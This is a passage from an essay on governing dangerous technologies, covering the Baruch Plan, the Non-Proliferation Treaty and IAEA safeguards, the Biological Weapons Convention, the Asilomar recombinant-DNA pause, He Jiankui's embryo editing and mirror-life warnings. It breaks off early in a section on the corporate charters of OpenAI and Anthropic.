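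This problem predated Baruch. The consultants had also made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and the last part of their report, in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reassured Americans that a breakdown during the transition would leave them in a favourable position. They left the rest of the schedule to diplomats, reasoning that the order of steps would affect whether other nations accepted the plan but not whether it worked. They were right, but getting other nations to accept the plan was the hardest part. Small matching steps might have helped if the two sides had had similar things to give up. But the United States could rebuild a bomb it had dismantled, while the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its mines secret again once American generals had seen them on a map.

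The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than it seemed from the speeches. If a great power had started building bombs in defiance of the Authority, the only serious sanction would have been war, and a UN vote would neither have caused nor prevented one. But the Soviet Union had good reason to fear being outvoted. On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could have expected similar majorities in an Authority that answered to the same governments. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

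Historians disagree about whether either side was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe think the consultants believed in their plan, but that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. They also mention a harsher view, that Baruch designed his version as a ploy. The Soviet record also gives reason for doubt. Cables from Stalin's archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that in November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet position because the Americans were attacking its absence. Stalin approved two days later. The cables show that both men followed the talks closely, but not that either wanted an agreement. Gromyko said decades afterwards that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Such recollections can be self-serving, but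 this one is consistent with Stalin's decision to order a crash programme in August 1945, before the Americans had proposed any plan.

A fairer schedule might not have rescued the Baruch Plan, but it would have shown whether the Soviet Union was rejecting the terms or the whole idea. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who look to this episode for guidance on AI tend to take it as a warning that rivals will reject a plan that seems to lock in one country's lead.

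### The bargain of 1968

The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, followed by Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By then the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, and they drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, including North Korea, whose status is disputed.

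| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them |
| II | The other parties will not acquire or make them |
| III | Those other parties accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, and nobody exports such material to them without it |
| IV | Every party keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others will do so |
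| V | Nuclear-weapon states will share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions (nobody has found a use for it) |
| VI | All parties will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |
| VII | Regions may set up nuclear-free zones |
| VIII | Amendments need the consent of all the nuclear-weapon states, and a conference may review the treaty every five years |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 |
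| X | A party may withdraw on three months' notice |
| XI | The official texts and where governments keep them |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament by the nuclear powers. They also gained more confidence that their neighbours would not acquire them, a benefit the treaty does not list.

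Article X allows a party to leave the treaty if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain these events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it can leave whether or not they accept the explanation. A state can therefore import reactors and train engineers under Article IV, then leave under Article X and keep the knowledge. Few governments would have renounced the bomb forever without such a clause, so the drafters could hardly have omitted it. Article X also called for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely.

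### How inspectors count plutonium

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957. States keep their dangerous plants and the agency checks that no material goes missing, an arrangement close to the one that the consultants of 1946 thought hopeless. The agency measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that matters for a bomb) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

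Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 900 and ships out 880. It should have 120 left, so if inspectors measure 115, the plant has 5 kilograms of "material unaccounted for". There may have been no theft, since plutonium sticks to pipes and instruments are imperfect. If the typical error over a year is 1 percent of the plutonium received, or 9 kilograms, a shortage of 5 is ordinary. But a thief could take a full significant quantity and leave a shortage no larger than the typical error.

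The International Atomic Energy Agency wants to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium within about a month, because converting separated plutonium into bomb parts might take only weeks. More frequent inventories help detect a sudden theft but are less effective against a slow one. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which can show that nobody opened a container even when weighing it can't confirm its contents. Critics argue that the 8-kilogram threshold is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms.

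Accounting for declared nuclear material does not reveal material that a government never declared. Iraq joined the treaty at the start and passed regular inspections at its Tuwaitha research centre in the 1980s while secretly working on enrichment, partly in other buildings on the same site. Inspectors learned how far this work had progressed only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must report far more, including its uranium mines, enrichment research and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve questions, usually on 24 hours' notice. They can also take swabs, which may reveal a few particles of enriched uranium years after someone has cleaned a room. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary and does not let inspectors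 search wherever they like.

Verification can support restraint only when the other side believes the result, and in 2003 the United States did not believe the inspectors in Iraq. That March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month, and its own search teams eventually reached the same conclusion.

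### Nine nuclear states

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them; India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. Kennedy was warning about what might happen without agreements to prevent it, and his figure largely reflected which countries would be able to build a bomb, so the difference between his figure and today's total doesn't measure the treaty's effect. Even so, dozens of countries that could have built a bomb did not.

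South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk ordered the programme closed. It dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and told the world about them in 1993. Inspectors compared years of production records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing. De Klerk's decision was mainly due to the end of the Cold War in southern Africa and the approaching end of white rule. The treaty did not cause it, but did give South Africa a recognised way to prove that the bombs were gone.

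North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea announced in January 2003 that it needed only one more day to complete its withdrawal. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

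Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration from tiny traces of material and warned the world 13 years before the country's first nuclear test. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, partly because China objected and partly because a war could have destroyed Seoul. Baruch had worried about this gap between detection and punishment, but abolishing the veto, as he proposed, would not have removed the threat of North Korean artillery to Seoul.

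### Iran and the loss of inspections

In 2002, an exile group exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building in secret. In a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits and reduced the inspectors' access. By June 2025, according to the agency, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. At 60 percent enrichment, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level.

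On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

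Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, but inspectors have lost track of the uranium. A September 2025 agreement on new inspection procedures let them return only to sites that had not been bombed. Another war began in February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear facilities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA inspected only the Bushehr power station in the latest quarter.

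IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied the following month that blaming his country for the disruption reverses cause and effect (PressTV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Both have a point. Inspectors were working in Iran until the bombing, and a government under attack has an obvious reason not to reveal where its remaining uranium is. But Iran had been restricting inspectors for years before the bombing, and the treaty makes no exception for states that feel threatened.

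Other governments may notice that Iran stayed in the treaty without building nuclear weapons and suffered two bombing campaigns, while North Korea left, built them and has not been bombed. This comparison makes staying in the treaty look less attractive, though it is incomplete because North Korea could already devastate Seoul with conventional artillery.

The dispute also kept the treaty's 2026 Review Conference, held in New York in April and May, from adopting a final document. The draft said that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference works by consensus, so its president,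 Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the document forward. Russia, China and Iran also blocked his attempt to save a decision on improving the review process, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

This was the third failure in a row. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and Russia did so in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had seized. All 191 parties in effect have a veto at these conferences, whereas Baruch wanted to take it away from five governments. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conferences should stop centring on regional disputes, even if they can't ignore them. The treaty's legal obligations continue whether or not a conference agrees on a text. But the parties meet partly to show one another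 that they still expect the treaty to hold, and the next review conference is not until 2031.

### Alliances, cost and the treaty

Many countries that renounced the bomb had reasons besides the treaty. Japan and West Germany had American protection. Sweden had a serious weapons programme in the 1950s and 1960s, and dropped it partly because it would have taken money from conventional forces. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while its government was secretly pursuing a bomb and trying to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. It cancelled the purchase because the United States put their alliance in question.

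States that don't want nuclear weapons are the most willing to sign the treaty, so a simple comparison of members and non-members overstates the treaty's effect. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 and still found that members were less likely to pursue the bomb, though statistical corrections can't capture everything a government knows about its own plans. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, found in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programmes, but did much less to deter states with few ties to the country.

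The treaty and this pressure probably work better together than either would alone. A rule nearly every state has accepted lets Washington present its demands as enforcement rather than bullying, and it gives exporters a common standard for deciding whom to refuse. Inspections also help rivals who would rather not race. Argentina and Brazil both had suspicious nuclear programmes in the 1980s, and each worried about the other. They opened their plants to each other and set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, before either had joined the treaty. This looks like the first of the two developers' games, in which each side needed only enough confidence in the other. Verification can provide that confidence, but it can do little to restrain a government that wants the bomb whatever its neighbours do.

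### Five states that may keep what the rest renounce

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualifies because it tested a bomb in 1964, and India can never qualify because it first tested in 1974. The date was a good focal point because it recognised the five powers that already had the bomb and would not have signed a treaty that took it away. It is a poor argument for a right to nuclear weapons, and the drafters did not claim that the five were wiser or more peaceful than anyone else.

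India has always called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory and has never signed it. In 2008, at American urging, the main nuclear exporters let India buy civilian nuclear technology anyway. States that had given up nuclear weapons to get such access could fairly ask what they had gained.

One defence of the treaty is that an unequal rule can still benefit those it treats worse. Egypt is safer if Saudi Arabia has no bomb, even though France has one. Almost every government has also consented to the treaty. By the standard that Buchanan and Keohane proposed for international institutions, it does well on benefits but badly on integrity, because the conduct of the five recognised nuclear states does not match the goal they profess in Article VI. The World Court held unanimously in 1996 that they must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as start them. The world has about 12,000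 nuclear warheads, far fewer than in the 1980s, but most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, the last of which has expired. Flatoff and Kimball report that at the 2026 conference the five disagreed about almost everything but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the deleted passages, including a pledge of no first use and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely.

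Frustration with the five nuclear states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty led other states to write the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021. It bans all its members from possessing nuclear weapons, threatening to use them or hosting another country's. A nuclear state may join after destroying its weapons, or join first and destroy them on an agreed timetable under an international authority that the members have yet to designate. About half of the world's states have signed or joined. None of them has nuclear weapons, and no member of NATO has joined.

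Supporters of the prohibition treaty hope to stigmatise nuclear weapons, as earlier campaigns helped build the norm against using them. Critics say such pressure works mainly on democracies, where campaigners can organise, and might weaken those democracies against governments that jail protesters. The prohibition treaty has the stronger claim to fairness, but it binds only states that had already renounced the bomb. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty got the nuclear powers to accept some duties by exempting them from the main one, which is to forgo nuclear weapons.

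### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies the same rules to all its members. It prohibits developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile use, and nearly 190 states have joined. It has no inspectorate, but a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the suspect can veto action if it is a permanent member.

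President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, so the United States risked little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that keep the convention's official texts, used it as cover for a secret weapons programme. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died downwind. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

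Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. They were wrong, but the convention gave them no way to find out, and the United States could not prove its innocence. The consultants of 1946 had predicted that suspicion would have this effect.

An inspectorate for biological weapons would have had a harder job than the IAEA. Germs multiply, so a stolen vial can become a stockpile in a few weeks, and inspectors would have no threshold quantity to track like the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium. A vaccine factory also uses much the same equipment as a weapons plant. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would have made a programme as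 large as the Soviet Biopreparat much harder to hide. The State Department still accuses Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which both deny, and no international inspector has the authority to check.

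## Scientists' moratoria on dangerous biology, from Asilomar to mirror life

Biologists have sometimes paused their own research before any government told them to. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about an experiment that Paul Berg's group at Stanford was planning. The group wanted to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. It would then put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

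By 1973 many more laboratories could hope to do this sort of work. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two Californian biologists, had used an enzyme to cut DNA so that pieces from different sources would stick together, and had got bacteria to copy the combined DNA, known as recombinant DNA. Colleagues who heard about it at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy put Berg in charge.

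### Why the pause of 1974 held

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and called for an international meeting early the next year.

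Many scientists protested, but Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, found no known violation of the voluntary pause. The field was small, and its leading members knew one another and exchanged enzymes and bacterial strains. Boyer and Cohen, who had the biggest head start, gave it up by signing the letter. The letter appeared in three leading journals at once, which made the request common knowledge, since every laboratory could assume its rivals had read it.

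A biologist who broke the moratorium might have gained a few months on everyone else. But to get credit he would have had to publish, which would have proved the breach. He would then have had to ask the same colleagues to review his next grant application. Much of the funding came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, which could withhold it.

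The pause also lasted only seven months. Cook-Deegan thinks that biologists complied at first because they worried about the hazard, and later because they saw that a breach could lose them the public's trust. He doubts they would have tolerated heavier or scientifically dubious rules for long.

### Matching the laboratory to the risk

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Some, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to resume work without detailed restrictions. On the last morning the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards. Berg then called for a show of hands on the whole statement, which the organisers had spent the night writing, and only four or five people voted against it.

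*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
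| Low | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, weakened bacteria | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on the way out, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria | Making a virulent human germ resistant to more drugs |

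The scientists at Asilomar advised against some experiments for the time being, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make harmful substances.

The meeting's best idea was to use weakened bacteria. A strain that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory should die if it escapes, even if a technician is careless. The NIH later required that, for one grade of weakened strain, no more than about one cell in 100 million should perpetuate the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so spilling it could still leave about 10,000 survivors. Because some bacteria could survive a spill, the biologists also wanted physical barriers and worried about large volumes.

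### From a show of hands to a condition of funding

A new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. NIH (1976) issued its own, stricter guidelines on 23 June 1976. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three grades of weakened bacteria. The NIH director also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they used, so that publication would keep serving as a check.

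The guidelines were not law, but the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that a government agency could enforce them on researchers it funded. Private companies were free to ignore them. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Many companies submitted their plans to the NIH anyway.

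Some scientists broke the guidelines. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher in San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He seems to have misunderstood the difference. He destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that Cook-Deegan judged less safe. Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules in 1980 by putting recombinant DNA into two patients abroad. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, but Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to his reputation hurt him most.

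The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Experts who met in 1977 agreed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not turn it into a dangerous germ. The following year the agency lowered containment levels for most experiments and exempted some entirely. Talbot wrote in 1983 that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard in more than ten years of work. That doesn't show the pause was a mistake, because nobody knew this in 1974.

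### The citizens of Cambridge

Berg chose the guests at Asilomar, nearly all of whom were leading molecular biologists. A few lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, thought the meeting lacked ecologists. Neither the technicians who would handle the bacteria nor the people who lived near the laboratories had a say. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The participants received copies but never formally discussed it.

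Neighbours had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with the university, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein" (Time's *Doomsday*). The city council held its first hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*), and later extended it.

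The council also asked for a board to study the question. James Sullivan, the city manager, explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a panel of advocates from both sides because they would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed and some had an interest in the outcome. He instead picked eight residents, including an engineer, a nun, a nurse and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

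The members met twice a week for four months and ran their meetings like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony. In January 1977 they recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with some additions, mainly that P3 laboratories use weakened bacteria of at least the second grade. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the biologists George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board. The council made the recommendations law that February. Its rules also put representatives of the laboratory technicians on the committees overseeing the work, according to the National Library of Medicine.

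The Cambridge board makes Robert Dahl's idea of randomly chosen citizens' panels look more practical, although Sullivan picked its members himself. The board reached almost the same conclusion as the scientists, but people with no stake in the research had questioned them first. Its decision also bound everyone doing the research in the city, whoever funded it. In 1978 the NIH took a step in the same direction by requiring each university's safety committee to include at least two outsiders.

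### Did scientists choose the question?

In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff and two colleagues argue that the Asilomar scientists kept control by narrowing the question to the risks they knew best. Microbiologists are the obvious people to ask about how to stop bacteria from escaping, but they have no special authority on whether anyone should redesign living things or who would own the results. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled that people in the 1970s feared changes to human evolution as well as new plagues, but the meeting dealt only with safety. Even the Cambridge board had orders to consider only whether P3 research might harm public health in the city.

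The critics add that the scientists had much to gain. Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces how early experiments by two of Berg's graduate students caused excitement as well as fear. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

Berg's defence was that safety was the urgent problem and three and a half days left no time for other issues. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the conference began an exceptional era of public discussion of science policy. The organisers did invite reporters, and without the published letter Vellucci would probably have had nothing to hold a hearing about. But telling the public about a decision doesn't give it a part in making it, and the organisers' reply doesn't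 really address who set the agenda. Berg himself thought the approach had limits, and warned in 2008 that scientists should work out rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. AI companies are making their pledges in a field that company scientists already dominate.

### He Jiankui's experiment

By 2015 CRISPR, a cheap new tool, had made it realistic to edit the genes of human embryos, and any child born from an edited embryo could pass the changes on. That spring Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, joined other scientists in urging colleagues not to try it. In *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium*, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) replied that such calls were no substitute for a richer public debate. In December the organisers of an international summit, chaired by Baltimore, said it would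 be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety problems were solved and there was broad agreement in society.

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a safe way to keep fathers from passing it on, so the twins stood to gain little from a risky procedure. A third edited child was born later.

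Almost nothing that had restrained biologists in 1974 applied to He Jiankui. Thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and fertility treatment takes place in private. He expected the announcement to make him famous, so publication was a motive for the breach rather than a deterrent. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some advised him against them, but none spoke out publicly, and there was no obvious body to tell. In 1971 one telephone call had been enough because Berg was willing to listen.

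The consensus was also less clear than it sounded. In 2017 a committee of the American national academies had concluded that trials of embryo editing might one day be permissible under strict conditions, and He Jiankui cited its report to support his work. A ban on all edited pregnancies is easier to apply than a conditional rule, because an ambitious scientist may be tempted to decide for himself that the conditions have been met.

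Chinese guidelines already barred what He had done, but they carried no criminal penalties. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It found that they had forged ethical review papers, sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000). In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo in a woman, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases.

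Other scientists condemned He almost unanimously but disagreed about what to do next. In March 2019 Berg and 17 others called on governments to adopt a temporary worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited babies. Some colleagues thought this too rigid, and the World Health Organization's advisers eventually recommended a registry of experiments and a way to report suspicious ones. When Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he is not known to have gone further. By 2025, however, American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

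### A warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would have all of these molecules reversed. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because every molecule would have to reverse at once. But chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA. If biologists learn to build an ordinary bacterium from lifeless parts, they could in principle build a mirror one from mirror versions of those parts.

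In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) urged that nobody make mirror bacteria. Its 38 authors included scientists who had long hoped to make a mirror cell. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. Viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. The authors could not rule out that it would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

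They estimated that no one would be able to make mirror life for at least a decade. Jack Szostak, one of the authors, told a journalist that it was probably quite some way off, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) estimates 10 to 50 years.

The Asilomar method does not work for this danger. Scientists could make a mirror bacterium depend on an artificial nutrient, but it might evolve out of that dependence, and someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily once the bacterium existed. A few thousand bacteria surviving a spill would also matter far more than usual if no other organism could eat them. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that governments and funders not allow research aimed at making mirror bacteria, even disabled ones. They would also bar making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, which are steps towards a mirror bacterium, and consider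 monitoring sales of the ingredients. They would still allow most work on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve, since most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. Adamala and colleagues reply that common bacteria, including *E. coli*, can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that engineers could add the ability to digest ordinary glucose. Nobody can settle the matter by building the organism. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but those tests will provide less direct evidence than the ones that reassured biologists about *E. coli* in the 1970s. The proposed ban would stay in force until somebody produced compelling evidence of safety, so it could easily become permanent.

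Others think a ban is premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. But mirror bacteria promise nothing like the benefits of the transistor. Their main foreseeable use is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. Restraint should therefore be easier than with nuclear weapons. A country that made mirror bacteria would gain little and endanger its own people, so it has hardly any reason to race. It would be harder to restrain a scientist who, like He Jiankui, is sure that his own precautions are good enough.

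The warning led to meetings in 2025, including a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar in February and others at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and the University of Manchester in September. Also in 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror life. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited mirror life when it set its Doomsday Clock at 85 seconds to midnight, and complained that the international community still had no plan for it.

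Few scientists now defend making a mirror bacterium, but scientists still disagree about how far short of one research should stop. Much of the disagreement concerns the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. It could make mirror drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory is working towards a mirror ribosome, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror molecules because of an organism that nobody is close to making. A ban on living mirror cells alone would be as easy to recognise as the line against nuclear use, but a violation might be discovered only after the cell existed. Banning the ribosome as well would leave more time to react, but it would stop work that may be useful and is not dangerous in itself.

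## The corporate charters of OpenAI and Anthropic

Few of the biologists who paused their work in 1974 had investors, although they did have rivals. An AI company that pauses keeps paying for its computers while customers leave for competitors, and its shareholders are likely to object. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic expected this and wrote a public purpose into their companies' legal structures, hoping it would bind whoever was in charge once enormous sums were at stake.

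### What company law can bind

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, which in practice means looking after the shareholders' money. In July 2026, a court in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, held that such directors must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (Gadinis 2026).

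Courts seldom second-guess business decisions, so directors can usually justify caution by saying that a disaster would hurt the share price. That argument is weakest when the disaster would mainly harm people outside the company. Founders who want directors to have more freedom to be cautious can change whose interests the directors serve or who appoints them.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must pursue its charitable purpose, and the state's attorney general can take them to court if they don't. But a nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares, and training frontier AI costs billions of dollars.

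A public benefit corporation can sell shares, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in its certificate of incorporation. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, and in a listed company they must own 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The duty is also so loose that one board could delay a risky model at a cost of $2 billion, another could release it on schedule, and both could probably show that they had balanced the interests.

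Founders can also create a special share whose holders elect some of the directors, and give it to people with no financial stake. If a trust holds the share, the trustees must use it for the purpose stated in the trust's terms.

### OpenAI's promises

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In 2018 it published a statement of principles that it called its charter. This is separate from its certificate of incorporation, which is what lawyers usually mean by a corporate charter. In the statement, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter defined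 AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

If the two developers could rely on such a promise, the one behind would drop out before the most dangerous stretch of the race. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and had good enough values. No outsider had an obvious way to enforce the promise, and a company under pressure could easily find fault with a rival's values.

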